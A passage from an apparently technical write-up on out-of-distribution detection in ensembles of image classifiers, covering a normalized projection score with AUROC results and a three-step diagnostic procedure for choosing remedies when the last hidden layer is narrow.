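Each column of $C$ is a learned direction of length 1. With 32 directions, the AUROCs on the same ResNet-18 were 80.7% and 90.6%. Dividing by the length of $z$ helped on this network, but on another it lowered the SVHN AUROC from 79.4% to 30.0%, because length had been the useful signal.

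This score needs a layer with more dimensions than there are directions. If the directions span the whole layer, $\|C^{\top}z\|$ equals $\|z\|$, so $S$ is 1 for every input. The undivided score failed in a related way in a test on MNIST. In a layer with 128 units, its AUROC on unseen digits was 86.6% with 32 directions but 13.9% with 128.

### A short diagnostic procedure

Published tests don't show which remedy works best when the last hidden layer is narrow. DUQ, anti-regularisation, and Tiulpin and Blaschko's method all produced uncertainty away from the training data on the two-moons dataset, but that dataset has two-dimensional inputs and doesn't limit the width of the hidden layers. Before choosing a remedy, one can test a trained ensemble on in-distribution validation images and several kinds of OOD images.

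1. **Measure the effective dimension.** Compute it for each member, separately for familiar and OOD images, using many more images than the layer has units. Also check whether OOD representations leave the main directions of the familiar ones. If they don't, new heads on the same encoder are unlikely to help, and the members need different encoders.

2. **Count confident agreement.** Find the share of OOD images to which every member gives the same class with more than 95% probability, and compare it with the average share for one member. If one member is confident on 30% of the images and all five agree confidently on 27%, averaging removes few mistakes. Anchoring or different training objectives are then worth testing. If the share falls to 3%, a low AUROC probably has another cause, such as uncertainty about familiar images.

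3. **Test feature density on the images that remain.** Compare the confidently misclassified OOD images with familiar images that receive similar confidence. If density in the last layer separates them, add a density score or try a distance-based last layer. If only earlier layers separate them, include those layers. If no layer does, train a classifier on the representations with OOD labels to check whether the density score is missing usable information. If that classifier also fails, try pretraining or a new encoder.

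The chosen remedy should be tested on at least one OOD dataset that was not used in any of the three steps, because a score that works on images of house numbers may fail on images of unfamiliar animals.
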